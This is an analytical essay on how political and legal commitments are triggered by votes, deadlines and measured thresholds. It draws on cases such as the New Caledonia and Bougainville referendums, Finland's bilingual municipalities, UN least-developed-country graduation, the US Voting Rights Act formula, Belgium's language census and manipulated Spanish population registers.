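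A frozen roll excludes more people every year. *After Bougival* (Devpolicy Blog, 2026) reports that by 2026 this one excluded 37,492 French nationals in a territory of 268,000 people. *French Constitutional Council approves changes to New Caledonia's electoral roll* (Decloitre, 2026) reports a rise from 7 to 17 per cent and applies these figures to locally born residents, but it also puts that group at about 10,500 people, only 4 per cent of the population. The percentages more plausibly describe everyone the roll excludes.

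French governments then tried to replace the Accord. A text negotiated at Bougival, near Paris, in July 2025 would have created a State of New Caledonia inside the French Republic. To avoid another series of referendums, a supplement of January 2026 would have allowed the remaining powers to be transferred at any time, subject to reinforced majorities and the approval of New Caledonians (Islands Business' *New Caledonia agreement signed in Paris*). Gosselin defended this approach, arguing that yes-or-no referendums harden positions and increase tensions. The FLNKS opposed it, and the National Assembly rejected the bill by 190 votes to 107 on 2 April 2026.

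Parliament did make one smaller change, adding 10,575 locally born people to the provincial roll. The Constitutional Council approved this a month before the elections of 28 June 2026. According to Devpolicy Blog, 4,145 of those added were Kanaks under customary law. In September, *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), an article in the Basque nationalist weekly Enbata, described both the FLNKS and the loyalists as more hardline, with some room between them for parties that might accept independence in association with France. The Accord does not provide for a fourth referendum. Its institutions stay in force until the French parliament, and then New Caledonia's voters, approve a replacement.

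### Bougainville

The war in Bougainville grew out of anger over the Panguna copper mine, which filled a valley with waste and paid local landowners very little. About 15,000 people died before the 1998 ceasefire. In a paper reproduced by Bougainville News (2018), the constitutional lawyer Anthony Regan called the peace agreement the product of "a succession of compromises" over more than two years of negotiation. The separatists got a guaranteed referendum with independence as an option, while the national government got the final decision and a long delay before the vote.

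The Bougainville peace agreement, reproduced in full in the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 October 2001 from the Secretary-General* (2001), required Papua New Guinea to hold a referendum between ten and fifteen years after Bougainville elected its first autonomous government. The two governments would agree on the exact date, taking account of weapons disposal and good governance. Only Bougainville's government could decide not to hold the vote, and it had to consult the national government first.

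Neutral observers from the United Nations decided whether the condition on weapons was met. Former fighters locked their guns in containers with two keys, one for their commander and one for the observers. The constitutional amendments took effect only when the observers verified that the weapons were secure. The parties also agreed to finish the disposal plan before electing the autonomous government, so slow disarmament could delay the start of the fifteen years. Sam Kauona, a spokesman for the rebels, had complained in January 2001 that it was "unfair" to make the vote conditional only on the rebels' disarmament (Green Left's *BOUGAINVILLE*).

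Good governance was harder to measure. The benchmarks included democracy, transparency, human rights and the rule of law but set no figure for any of them, and disagreements went to a dispute procedure. The text also contradicted itself by guaranteeing a vote "in any case" by the fifteenth year, but only once the conditions "have been met". A government that wanted to delay could have relied on the second phrase. The two governments held the vote in late 2019, about seven months before the window closed in June 2020, and nobody had to resolve the contradiction.

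Papua New Guinea's parliament wrote the agreement into the constitution by unanimous votes in 2002, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Bougainville Peace Agreement*. Parliament could not then cancel the promised referendum alone, because any change to the referendum provisions also needed the support of two-thirds of Bougainville's legislature.

Bertie Ahern, who had negotiated the Good Friday Agreement as Ireland's prime minister, chaired the referendum commission. He announced 176,928 votes for independence and 3,043 for greater autonomy within Papua New Guinea, as reported in The Japan Times' *Bougainville people vote to create world's newest nation* (2019). Independence received 98.3 per cent of these votes.

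The result didn't bind Papua New Guinea. The agreement required the two governments to consult about it, and then gave the national parliament "final decision-making authority". In June 2026 the prime minister's office said that ratification would need an absolute majority of three-quarters (Infobae's *Aunque obtuvo más del 97% en un plebiscito, Papúa Nueva Guinea rechaza* (2026)). The peace agreement had not specified a majority. On 2 December 2026, about seven years after the referendum, parliament rejected ratification by 81 votes to 25.

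Bougainville's vice-president, Ezekiel Masatt, accused the Speaker of imposing the three-quarters rule in breach of existing agreements, according to Boursorama's *Bougainville fustige le refus par la Papouasie-Nouvelle-Guinée de lui accorder l'indépendance* (2026). The rule required votes from 89 of the 118 members, but the motion fell far short of even a simple majority, so the dispute over the threshold probably did not change the outcome. Members feared that other regions would follow Bougainville and that the country would lose its copper and gold.

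Ishmael Toroama, Bougainville's president, said the decision was not final and that he would keep seeking independence. In 2025 he had announced a unilateral declaration for 1 September 2027 (FBC News' *Top Pacific diplomats to talk on Bougainville independence*). By December 2026 his government planned to declare full autonomy on that date and independence by the end of the decade.

### Five choices in the design of a vote

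| Choice | New Caledonia | Bougainville |
|---|---|---|
| Who calls the vote | Congress, or France if Congress sets no date; a third of Congress for a repeat | The two governments, by agreement |
| On what evidence | None | Weapons disposal and good governance |
| Who may vote | Long-term residents and people with local family ties | Electors in Bougainville and Bougainvilleans living elsewhere |
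| Whether a lost vote can be repeated | Twice, each time in the second year after a refusal | No provision |
| Whether the result binds | A vote for independence means full sovereignty | No, the national parliament decides |

Neither settlement required anyone to estimate support for independence before calling the vote. This avoided the problem that Raymond McCord took to court in Belfast, because no minister had to interpret opinion polls. It also meant that the timing did not depend on public opinion. New Caledonia voted when support was 43 per cent, too low to oblige a minister to call a vote under Northern Ireland's test. Support in Bougainville was so high in 2019 that it had probably passed 50 per cent many years earlier, but people there still had to wait for a vote.

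The delay in Bougainville had other purposes. It gave the region time to disarm and build a government. It also gave Papua New Guinea time to try to make autonomy attractive enough that people might choose to stay, though the vote suggests this failed.

Both settlements set out in advance the main rules on who could vote, although the details for Bougainvilleans living elsewhere needed further consultation. This was a sensible precaution, since a dispute over identifying eligible voters has helped to prevent a promised referendum in Western Sahara.

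### When the vote comes too early

When an official calls a poll too soon and voters reject the proposal, the losing side has to wait before it can try again. The length of that wait matters most when the result is close.

Suppose a vote fails with support at s per cent, support then grows by g points a year, and the law forbids another vote for w years. Support reaches 50 per cent after (50 − s)/g years. If that is less than w, the early vote delays the majority's chance to vote by w − (50 − s)/g years. The table uses g = 1.14, the rate at which outright support for Irish unity has grown.

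| Support when the vote is lost | Delay with a two-year wait | Delay with a seven-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 49 per cent | 1.1 years | 6.1 years |
| 46 per cent | None | 3.5 years |
| 42 per cent | None | None |

A heavy defeat causes no delay, because the waiting period ends before a majority would have formed anyway, but a narrow defeat under the seven-year rule delays unity by most of the seven years. So a minister who calls a poll when the evidence is almost good enough may harm the cause of unity more than one who calls it far too soon. The calculation assumes that support grows steadily and that the defeat changes nobody's mind. A heavy defeat could well discourage supporters, and the early vote would then cause a longer delay than the table shows.

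New Caledonia's short intervals avoided long delays, but the Accord allowed only three votes. Three votes held two years apart span about four years. At 1.14 points a year, support would grow by 4.6 points in that time, so a side that began below 45.4 per cent would still lack a majority at the third vote. Support in New Caledonia grew faster than this between the first two votes, but the limit still made the timing of the last one very important. Northern Ireland has a longer wait between polls but no limit on their number.

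Like Northern Ireland's border poll of 1973, the New Caledonian vote of 2021 was a poor measure of opinion because one side boycotted it. It could not show whether support for independence had risen above or fallen below 47 per cent, but it had the same legal effect as a fully contested vote.

A minimum turnout would be a flawed remedy because it would give the smaller side a veto. Suppose that 47 per cent of the electorate favour independence and all stay at home, while 85 per cent of the others vote. Turnout is then 0.85 × 53, or about 45 per cent. A 50 per cent minimum would void the vote, and the smaller side could repeat this whenever it expected to lose. Requiring both sides to agree on the date, as in Bougainville, gives each a reason to take part but also lets either stall. A right to postpone the vote once, for a fixed period of perhaps a year, would be safer. In 2021 it would have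 allowed time for mourning without letting the independence parties put the vote off indefinitely.

### When the vote never comes

A referendum can't correct a trigger that fails to operate, because no vote is held. If a Secretary of State for Northern Ireland wrongly concludes that a majority for unity is unlikely, there is no border poll to reveal the mistake. People who want the vote can only keep producing evidence or go to court.

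A fixed window is meant to prevent this, and it seems to have done so in Bougainville. The national government had little to gain from the referendum, the date required its agreement, and the conditions gave it possible grounds for objecting, but it still helped hold the vote before the deadline. One case cannot prove that the deadline was the reason, but without it the national government could have kept finding fault with Bougainville's governance indefinitely.

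The Matignon Accords also fixed a date for a vote in New Caledonia, but that vote did not take place because both camps came to prefer a new agreement. A deadline protects a party that still wants the vote when the time comes, but it can't bind the parties if none of them does, and perhaps it should not.

In Bougainville, the more serious gap came after the vote. The negotiators set a latest date for the referendum but none for the consultations or parliament's decision. Papua New Guinea could therefore keep its promise to hold a vote within fifteen years and then take seven more to refuse the result. New Caledonia had a similar gap after a third vote against independence, when the Accord required the parties to meet but not to agree.

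James Marape, Papua New Guinea's prime minister, has proposed another fifteen years of wider autonomy. Sözcü's *Halkın yüzde 97'si ülke kurmak için referandumda 'evet' demişti* reports that Bougainville would fund 25 per cent of its own budget by 2031, 50 per cent by 2036 and 75 per cent by 2041, after which parliament would vote again on its status. The plan would add a gradual numerical indicator, which the 2001 agreement lacked. The indicator would be awkward because Bougainville's revenue may depend on whether the Panguna mine reopens. The plan as reported does not oblige parliament to accept independence even if Bougainville reaches all three targets. In response to the proposal, Masatt said there was "no appetite" for further talks.

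## Setting the threshold: level, persistence, re-entry and updating

New Caledonia and Bougainville voted by a deadline. When a commitment depends on a measurement instead, its drafters must choose a threshold. A threshold alone is rarely enough, because readings vary by chance, an indicator can cross the threshold and fall back, and a level that suited one decade may not suit the next.

### The general rule

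Let X be the indicator and T the threshold. Most thresholds fit a rule with two halves:

- The commitment falls due when X has been at or above T for k readings in a row.
- It lapses only when X falls below T − h.

If a low value is the cause for concern, the same rule works with the signs reversed.

T is the level at which the parties would want to act if they knew the true value of X. The number k is a persistence requirement that protects them against acting on one unusual reading. The gap h produces hysteresis, which means that the threshold for leaving a status differs from the one for entering it. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has the same kind of gap, because using 20 degrees for both would make it switch on and off all day.

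The Northwest Ordinance had neither protection. One reading was enough to trigger statehood (k = 1), and Illinois would have remained a state even if its population had later fallen. The case for requiring a second reading before a consequence begins is stronger when the consequence is harder to undo.

### The effect of a second reading

Suppose a town must provide services in a minority language once 8 per cent of its residents speak it. The town measures this share by a survey with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The true share is 7 per cent, one standard error below the threshold.

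1. A single survey wrongly reaches 8 per cent if it errs upwards by at least one standard error. The chance of that is about 16 per cent.
2. If the rule requires two surveys in a row and their errors are independent, both must err by that much. The chance is 0.159 × 0.159, or about 2.5 per cent.
3. With three surveys in a row it is about 0.4 per cent.

The difference grows when the town repeats the survey. If the true share stays at 7 per cent for ten surveys, the chance that at least one reaches 8 per cent is 82 per cent. The chance that two in a row do is 18 per cent. A rule with k = 1 will almost certainly misfire if the indicator stays just below the threshold for long.

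The price is delay when the threshold really has been crossed. The table gives the average number of readings before each rule takes effect.

| True value | One reading needed (k = 1) | Two in a row needed (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error below T | 6.3 | 46 |
| Exactly at T | 2 | 6 |
| One standard error above T | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Two standard errors above T | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Requiring a second reading delays action by about one reading interval when the measured value is well above the threshold, and by longer when it is close, because one low result restarts the count. The delay matters more when readings are far apart. An extra month is usually harmless, but if officials take a reading every ten years, waiting for another could deprive a generation of schoolchildren of promised services. If the commitment guards against a danger, acting late may also be worse than acting early, in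 which case k should be small.

This assumes that the surveys' errors are independent. If the two surveys' errors share half their variance, the chance that both surveys wrongly reach the threshold rises from 2.5 to about 6 per cent. If the errors are identical, the second survey adds no protection.

Hysteresis, the use of separate thresholds for gaining and losing a status, reduces repeated reversals after the first crossing. Suppose the true share settles at exactly 8 per cent and the town uses that figure as the threshold in both directions. Each survey is then equally likely to fall on either side, so the town's status will change at about every second survey. If the town loses its bilingual status only on a reading below 6 per cent, two standard errors lower, the chance of losing it is about 2 per cent at each survey. The town can then hire staff and print forms without expecting to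 undo the change soon.

The gap makes the rule less fair, because two towns with the same share of 7 per cent can have different duties if one used to be above 8 per cent. This difference is easier to defend when changing a town's status is expensive or when people have come to rely on that status.

### Finland's bilingual towns

Finland's *Language Act* (2003) sets different thresholds for a municipality to gain and lose bilingual status. The national languages are Finnish and Swedish, and a municipality with one language becomes bilingual if speakers of the minority language make up at least 8 per cent of its population or number at least 3,000. It returns to one language only if the minority numbers fewer than 3,000 and has also fallen below 6 per cent.

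Every ten years, Finland's government uses official statistics to decide by decree which municipalities are bilingual. A bilingual municipality must deal with residents in either Finnish or Swedish, and must put up public signs and issue council summonses and minutes in both. According to Folktinget (2023), an assembly that represents Finland's Swedish speakers, residents also have a right to health care and social services in both languages. It reports that 16 per cent of municipalities are bilingual or Swedish-speaking.

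In the notation above, T is 8 per cent, h is 2 percentage points and k is 1. A single reading is reasonable because the government relies on official population statistics rather than a small sample, and a second reading would take another decade. The gap between 8 and 6 per cent mainly guards against real but small movements, such as a few families leaving or a new housing estate.

The second criterion, of 3,000 people, has no such gap. How much protection a town gets therefore depends on its size.

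| Population of the town | Becomes bilingual at | Stops being bilingual below |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 minority speakers | 600 |
| 40,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

In a city of more than 50,000 inhabitants, 6 per cent of the population is more than 3,000 people, so the threshold for both entry and exit is 3,000. A city that dropped from 3,010 Swedish speakers to 2,990 would lose its status at the next decree. The fixed number does help minorities in growing cities, because if thousands of Finnish speakers move in, the Swedish speakers keep their services as long as their number holds, even though their share falls.

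If the municipal council recommends it, the government may also declare a municipality bilingual for the next ten years even though it no longer meets the test. The Act gives no matching power to drop the status early, so local politicians can use their discretion only to go beyond what the threshold requires.

### Leaving the list of least developed countries

The United Nations has a more complex rule for its list of least developed countries, which had 45 members in 2024. Countries on the list get help that other developing countries do not, including duty-free access to many export markets. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (2024) explains how countries join the list and how they leave it, which the UN calls graduation.

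The Committee, a group of 24 experts, reviews all developing countries every three years against three criteria. The first is gross national income (GNI) per person. The second is the human assets index, which combines six measures of health and education on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The third is the economic and environmental vulnerability index, which combines eight measures of exposure to shocks, such as dependence on a few exports. On this index, lower is better.

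| | Joining the list | Leaving the list |
|---|---|---|
| GNI per person (2024) | $1,088 | $1,306 |
| Human assets index | 60 | 66 |
| Vulnerability index | 36 | 32 |
| Criteria a country must meet | All three | Any two, or income alone above $3,918 |
| Reviews at which it must meet them | One | Two in a row |
| Consent of its government | Needed | Not needed |
| When the change takes effect | Immediately | Normally after three years |

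The Committee made leaving the list harder than joining it so that short-term fluctuations would not move countries on and off. In 2024, for example, Zambia's income was $1,113 per person, slightly too high for a country outside the list to join. Zambia stayed on the list because it met only one of the three criteria for leaving.

The second review matters most for countries near a threshold. Uganda qualified for the first time in 2024 with a human assets score of 66.3, 0.3 above the threshold, and an income of $909 per person, which is still below the level for joining. If its score falls below 66 at the next review and its income remains low, its count returns to zero. Without a persistence requirement, the Committee might have begun removing Uganda's support because of a small error in a literacy survey.

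The Committee also smooths the readings. It averages income over three years, and because reviews are three years apart, each average covers entirely new years, which makes the second income reading a fairly independent check. Other parts of the test overlap more between reviews. The export instability measure, one of eight in the vulnerability index, covers twenty years, so consecutive reviews share seventeen of them. A country that passes on that measure once will probably pass again three years later, whatever has happened in between.

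Even when a country meets the criteria for leaving, the Committee considers what the country would lose and hears its government's views, and it may defer its recommendation. It did so for Myanmar and the Comoros, although both had qualified at least twice in a row. It can also decline to add a country whose troubles look temporary, as it did with Cameroon in 1997. When the Committee recommends that a country leave, the UN's Economic and Social Council endorses the recommendation and the General Assembly sets the date.

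Governments can refuse to join. Zimbabwe met the criteria for joining at five reviews between 2006 and 2018 and objected each time. Countries cannot refuse to leave, presumably because few would give up the benefits voluntarily.

### Bangladesh's postponed graduation

Bangladesh, on the list of least developed countries since 1975, met the criteria for leaving in 2018 and again in 2021. It would normally have left in 2024, after the standard three years of preparation. The United Nations' *Graduation of Bangladesh, Lao People's Democratic Republic and Nepal* records that the General Assembly allowed five years because of Covid, which moved the date to 24 November 2026.

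Bangladesh continued to clear every threshold easily. At the 2024 review its income was $2,684 per person, twice the level required. LightCastle Partners (2026), a consultancy, reports $2,921 for 2026, with a human assets score of 79.4 and a vulnerability score of 23.7. But the country also had much to lose by leaving the list. According to Ajker Patrika's *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment*, 73 per cent of its exports benefit from preferences reserved for listed countries, and without them its exporters would face an average tariff of 12.5 per cent.

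In March 2025 Bangladesh's interim government considered asking for a delay in leaving the LDC group but decided against it. Its press secretary said that leaving would increase the country's dignity (Prothom Alo's *Graduation from LDC group in 2026 as scheduled*). A newly elected government took office on 17 February 2026 and asked for three more years the next day. In its letter, the government said that a series of crises had "severely disrupted" its preparations, citing the war in Ukraine, unstable energy prices, problems in the banks and the political upheaval of 2024 (Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation postponed by 3 years to November 2029*).

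The Committee found that Bangladesh faced "a very low risk" of falling back below the thresholds (The Financial Express' *Bangladesh's LDC graduation likely to be deferred* (2026)). It still supported an extension, though not the full three years, on condition that Bangladesh made significant progress on reform. The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) quotes the Committee's view that a shorter extension would be "more conducive for a sustainable graduation". Two days before that report appeared, the Bangladeshi government had described the Committee's response to its request for a 2029 date as positive.

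The General Assembly granted the full three years on 29 October 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline. *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026) reports that the decision passed by voice vote and no country objected. Nepal, which had made a similar request in May, got the same extension. Both countries are now due to leave the LDC category on 24 November 2029. For Bangladesh, that will be eleven years after it first met the criteria, compared with six on the standard timetable.

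The thresholds did not change. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Bangladesh's LDC Graduation* had argued in August that the UN asked at each stage whether a country met the criteria, "not whether it feels ready". The UN does choose which countries will leave the LDC category in roughly this way, but readiness strongly influenced the timing. The grounds for delay were also flexible. Ajker Patrika notes that the UN's framework does not accept a domestic political transition as a reason for an extension, yet the Committee thought Bangladesh's was complex enough to deserve consideration.

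There is a good case for the Assembly's extension. A sudden tariff on most of a poor country's exports could destroy jobs and perhaps undo some of the progress that the criteria measure. The European Union and Canada, which grant trade preferences to countries on the list, supported the extension, so it resembled a renegotiation more than a broken promise. But it makes the next date less credible. Solomon Islands had already obtained three extra years in 2023, and a government that expects another extension has less reason to use its preparation time (the time between the finding and the consequence) for difficult reforms.

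### The Voting Rights Act formula

The United States had the opposite problem, a threshold that nobody updated. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965 to stop state and local officials, mainly in the South, from preventing Black citizens from voting. Section 5 required certain places to get federal approval before changing any voting rule, and a formula in Section 4 determined which places were covered.

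A state or county came under the Voting Rights Act's formula if it met two conditions. It had used a "test or device", such as a literacy test, as a requirement for voting on 1 November 1964. And fewer than half of its voting-age residents were registered on that date, or fewer than half voted in that month's presidential election. Congress added data from 1968 when it renewed the Act in 1970, and from 1972 when it renewed it in 1975. In 1975 it also widened the definition of a test to include English-only election materials in places with a sizeable language minority.

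A place could thus become covered on a single reading. To leave, under the 1982 amendments, it had to convince a court that it had kept a clean record on voting discrimination for ten years. A rise in turnout was not enough, because the formula used only data from the old elections.

Congress renewed the requirement for 25 years in 2006 without changing the formula. Shelby County, in Alabama, challenged it. Black voter registration in Alabama had risen from 19 per cent in 1965 to 73 per cent in 2004, almost the same as the white rate. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress could not single out some states on the basis of forty-year-old facts that were no longer true. The Court left Section 5 in place, but without a formula the section no longer applied to any place automatically. The House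 passed replacement formulas in 2019 and 2021, but neither became law.

Newer data alone would not have repaired the formula. Congress had banned literacy tests nationwide, so no state could still meet the first condition, and a version that automatically used the latest election would have covered no states. Congress would have needed a new measure of discrimination, such as recent court findings against a state. Any new measure would have added some states and released others, which may be why a Congress that renewed the Act by huge majorities avoided the subject.

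Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, objected that Section 5 had itself caused part of the improvement. She compared ending it to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because one is not getting wet. Her argument applies to every exit threshold, because the indicator measures conditions with the commitment in force and may get worse when the commitment ends. Bangladesh's income, for example, partly reflects the trade preferences that the country will lose. A gap between the entry and exit thresholds leaves some room for such a decline. The UN also estimates in advance what each country would lose.

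On its own, the argument could justify keeping any restriction for ever. Requiring ten years of good conduct was a reasonable compromise, since a place could earn its release while the restriction still applied to it. The entry rule was the weakness, because by 2013 it picked out places by their behaviour in elections held before many of their voters were born.

### Fixed and revisable thresholds

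A fixed threshold protects whoever will benefit from the commitment, because the other side cannot raise it as the indicator gets close. How quickly it goes out of date depends on what it measures. Finland's earlier language law, as amended in 1975 (text on Finlex, the country's legal database), already used 8 per cent, and the figure still works because a share of the population means much the same in any decade. A threshold set in money goes out of date faster. The World Bank's limit for a low-income country rose by almost 9 per cent between 2020 and 2022, from $1,045 to $1,135. If the UN had fixed its income threshold in dollars, inflation alone would eventually have pushed very poor countries off the list.

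The Committee avoids this by tying its income thresholds to the World Bank's limit, which follows world inflation. The threshold for leaving is always 20 per cent above the threshold for joining. The leaving threshold changes at every review, but by a formula the Committee adopted in advance, and its real value stays constant. Where a suitable outside index exists, this is probably the best solution, since it keeps the threshold current without letting anyone move it for convenience.

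Tying a threshold to the performance of others works less well. Until 2014 the Committee set the thresholds for its other two criteria from the scores of a reference group of countries. A country could improve its schools and hospitals without getting closer to leaving if the rest of the group improved too. The Committee then fixed both thresholds at their 2012 levels, so that each country's progress would count regardless of how other countries did.

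Some changes do require judgement. At the 2021 review, a country could leave the LDC category on income alone if its income was twice the normal threshold, according to the United Nations' *Graduation from the LDC category*. By 2024 the Committee had raised the multiple to three. The 2024 scores suggest that this change did not spare any country an unwelcome graduation date, although it easily could have. Only Bangladesh, Kiribati and Djibouti had incomes between the old level and the new one, and all three also met the human assets criterion, so they qualified either way.

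The power to revise a threshold is more dangerous when the decider has a stake in the result. Suppose an indicator stands at 45, the threshold is 50, and the indicator grows by one point a year. If the decider also raises the threshold by one point every year, the indicator never reaches it, although each change looks small and may come with a plausible technical reason. AI laws carry this risk when they let an official revise a threshold for training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model.

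Drafters can limit the danger without giving up revision. They can give the power to people with no stake in the result, or require the consent of the side that would lose by the change, as Papua New Guinea did for the rules on Bougainville's referendum. They can also stop new thresholds from reopening old decisions, as the Committee does under its principle that changes to the criteria should not call its recent decisions into question. A renewal date alone does not ensure that a threshold stays current. Congress had to renew the Voting Rights Act's approval requirement several times, and after 1975 it did so without updating the data. It might have acted differently if the Act had made coverage expire unless Congress approved a formula based on recent elections.

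## Disputes over what is counted and who counts it

Even if a threshold is fixed, the parties can dispute the number they will compare with it. They may disagree about whom to count, what to ask them, or whether statisticians may change their methods. The people doing the counting may gain from a particular result, and a party that expects to lose may try to stop the count.

### Voters in Western Sahara

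Spain gave up its colony of Western Sahara in 1976. Morocco took over most of it, and the Polisario Front, an Algerian-backed movement of the local Sahrawi people, fought for independence. In 1991 the two sides began a ceasefire under a United Nations plan for a referendum, in which Sahrawis would choose between independence and joining Morocco. The planners started the voter list from Spain's 1974 census, which counted about 74,000 people.

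That census had missed some Sahrawis, many of them nomads or refugees. Polisario wanted a list close to the census, while Morocco wanted to add people living in Morocco whose tribes had ties to the territory. Both sides seem to have expected most of these extra voters to choose Morocco, so their dispute over who was a Sahrawi was also about who would win.

A UN Identification Commission interviewed the applicants individually, normally with a tribal leader, or sheikh, from each side present. Under the United Nations' rules, if one side sent no sheikh, the Commission relied on documents and the other side's sheikh. If neither side sent one, it used documents alone. Neither side could therefore block an interview by staying away, but they could still cause delay. The United Nations reported that the Commission was ready to begin on 8 June 1994, but that a disagreement about African observers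 held it up.

Three tribal groupings caused particular trouble. The UN had hoped to finish identifying their members by April 1999, but the work was still going on in November. By then the Commission had identified 42,774 applicants from these groupings, of whom 33,002 lived in Morocco and only 667 around Tindouf in Algeria, where Polisario has its camps. The UN said the Commission had found few of them eligible. The Moroccan news site Yabiladi reports that the Commission accepted 2,130 people out of 51,220. It presents these as the totals for the whole exercise, but they must cover only the three groupings, because the Commission had already identified 190,023 applicants overall. The full list of accepted voters had about 86,000 names.

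Applicants whom the Commission had rejected, and others, filed 79,000 appeals after the first part of the list appeared in July 1999, and the UN warned that the number could almost double. The appeals could easily have decided the referendum. If all 49,090 people rejected from the three groupings had won their appeals and voted for Morocco, independence would have needed the support of about 78 per cent of the original 86,000 voters to win, instead of just over half.

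Yabiladi blames the collapse on Polisario's refusal to admit thousands of Sahrawis. But Morocco had also said that it would not take part if any eligible Sahrawi lost the right to vote, in effect claiming to know who was eligible. In February 2000 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, pointed out that the plan also contained no means of enforcing the result. The UN gradually turned to negotiation instead. In October 2025 Security Council resolution 2797 took Morocco's proposal for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the basis for talks. No referendum had taken place by 2026.

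### Belgium's language census

In Belgium the parties mostly agreed about whom to count. They disagreed about what the answers meant.

Belgians speak Dutch in the north and French in the south, and Brussels, a mainly French-speaking city, lies inside the Dutch-speaking part. From 1846 the census included a question about language, but at first nothing depended on the answers, as Goetvinck (2009) explains in a factsheet on the municipalities around Brussels. A 1932 law then gave the answers legal force at two thresholds. If 30 per cent of a municipality's residents declared they spoke a language other than its official one, the municipality had to serve them in that language. At 50 per cent it had to change its official language, which moved the border between the language areas.

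Officials kept changing the census question on language. In 1866 people could choose one national language, a combination of several, or none, and it was unclear whether they should report their mother tongue, the languages they knew or the languages they used. In 1910 officials began asking bilingual people which language they spoke most often. The table shows how much the wording could matter in an imaginary Dutch-speaking municipality of 10,000 people, where 4,500 speak only Dutch, 2,000 only French and 3,500 both. In this example, 40 per cent of the bilingual residents mostly use French.

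| What the census counts | French speakers | Result under the 1932 law |
|---|---|---|
| People who speak only French | 20% | No change |
| People who mostly use French | 34% | Services in French |
| People who can speak French | 55% | French becomes the official language |

Once people knew what would follow from the census, they had a reason to treat its language question as a vote. A bilingual resident who wanted French schools and French-speaking officials could declare French without lying. Anyone comparing two censuses could not easily tell whether French speakers had moved in or existing residents had changed their answers.

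The 1947 census found that French speakers had passed 50 per cent in Ganshoren, Evere and Sint-Agatha-Berchem, which joined the bilingual Brussels area, and 30 per cent in four other municipalities. The results were so controversial that the government did not publish them until 1954. Flemish associations said that the censuses had been rigged, and more than 500 Flemish local authorities opposed holding another. Goetvinck reports the accusation without offering evidence for it. Sint-Stevens-Woluwe had earlier left the Brussels area under the same rule, because fewer than 30 per cent of its residents spoke French. But the overall trend favoured French, and the Flemish movement began to campaign for a fixed border, according to Canon van Vlaanderen's *The establishment of the language border*.

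The law required the next census to be held on 31 December 1960, but the government decided not to hold it. In the Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi prescrivant l'exécution en 1961 des recensements généraux* (1961), a bill put to the lower house of parliament, ministers admitted that this had left them in an irregular position. They proposed to hold the census in 1961 without a question about language, and to keep the 1947 results in force until a new law replaced them. Parliament abolished the language census in July 1961.

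A second bill followed in November. The Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi modifiant les limites de provinces, arrondissements et communes* (1961) proposed to fix the language areas, starting from the findings of an expert body called the Harmel Centre. It replaced the threshold rule, which was tied to the ten-yearly census, with a list of 18 municipalities that would offer services in a second language. No future census could alter that list. Parliament settled the border in 1962 and 1963. As a result, Belgium has had no official figures on language since, and researchers make rough estimates from sources such as election results and the language in which people request their identity cards.

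### Kirkuk's missing census

Kirkuk, an oil-producing province in northern Iraq, has large Kurdish, Arab and Turkmen communities. Saddam Hussein's government drove out many Kurds and settled Arabs in their place. After his fall, Kurdish leaders wanted the chance to join the province to the autonomous Kurdistan Region. Article 140 of Iraq's 2005 constitution required the government to complete three steps by 31 December 2007: first reverse the forced population changes ("normalisation"), then conduct a census, and finally hold a referendum in Kirkuk and other disputed areas.

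Iraq's government missed the deadline in Article 140 of the constitution, which did not say what would happen in that case. Some Arab and Turkmen politicians argued that the article had expired. Kurdish politicians replied that a government could not cancel a duty by failing to perform it. In 2019 Iraq's Federal Supreme Court held that the article was still in force, but the ruling did not make anyone carry it out.

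Opponents could use each step to stop the next. There was no agreement on when normalisation was complete, so a census would have counted a population that at least one community considered illegitimate. Partly for this reason, successive governments postponed the national census. Meanwhile, control of the province changed. Kurdish forces took the city of Kirkuk in 2014, when the Iraqi army fled from Islamic State, and federal forces took it back in 2017.

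Iraq held a full national census in November 2024, its first since 1987. The government left out a question about ethnicity, just as Belgium had dropped its language question in 1961 so that the rest of the census could go ahead. Omitting the ethnicity question was probably the only way to count people in Kirkuk without a crisis. But the referendum on the province's future has still not taken place. The census recorded who was living there in 2024, and the parties had never agreed that all of those people, and only those people, should vote.

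### Spanish municipalities and Goodhart's law

In Spain, the central government gives municipalities grants that depend on their population, and treats them more generously once they pass certain sizes. The government used to take the population figures from the census, but then switched to registers that the municipalities themselves keep. In a working paper, *'Hold that ghost'*, Foremny, Jofre-Monseny and Solé-Ollé (2015) studied how the figures changed after the switch.

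Economists use the term "notch" for a point at which a payment jumps. A notch can tempt officials to add names to a count. Suppose a grant pays €100 per resident, rising to €117 for every resident once the population exceeds 5,000. A town of 4,950 people receives €495,000, but with 51 more names it would receive €585,117. Each added name is worth almost €1,800 on average, compared with €100 in a town of 3,000.

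The method compares how many towns fall just below 5,000 with how many fall just above it. Across many towns, the two counts should be about equal without manipulation, because ordinary births, deaths and house moves don't depend on that number. If officials are inflating their figures, some towns that belong just below the line will appear just above it. Foremny, Jofre Monseny and Solé Ollé (2017) found this pattern in *'Ghost citizens'*, the published version of the study, with too many municipalities above the thresholds and a gap below them.

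That pattern alone would not prove cheating, since a mayor might have attracted real residents by building houses. But the registers also listed people who showed no sign of living in the municipality, the "ghost citizens" of the title. Foremny and colleagues concluded that manipulation explained the pattern better than real growth. Most of the manipulation came from handling foreign residents' registrations incorrectly. Presumably some of these residents had moved away without telling the town hall, so an official could inflate the population by leaving their names on the register.

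The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government relies on it to control something. People now usually put Goodhart's law more simply, saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The Spanish registers show how this happens. While the grants depended on the census, a town hall had little reason to keep people on its register who didn't live there, and the register could serve as a fair guide to the population. Once money depended on the register, officials could raise the count without raising the population, and in some towns the count stopped matching the number of residents.

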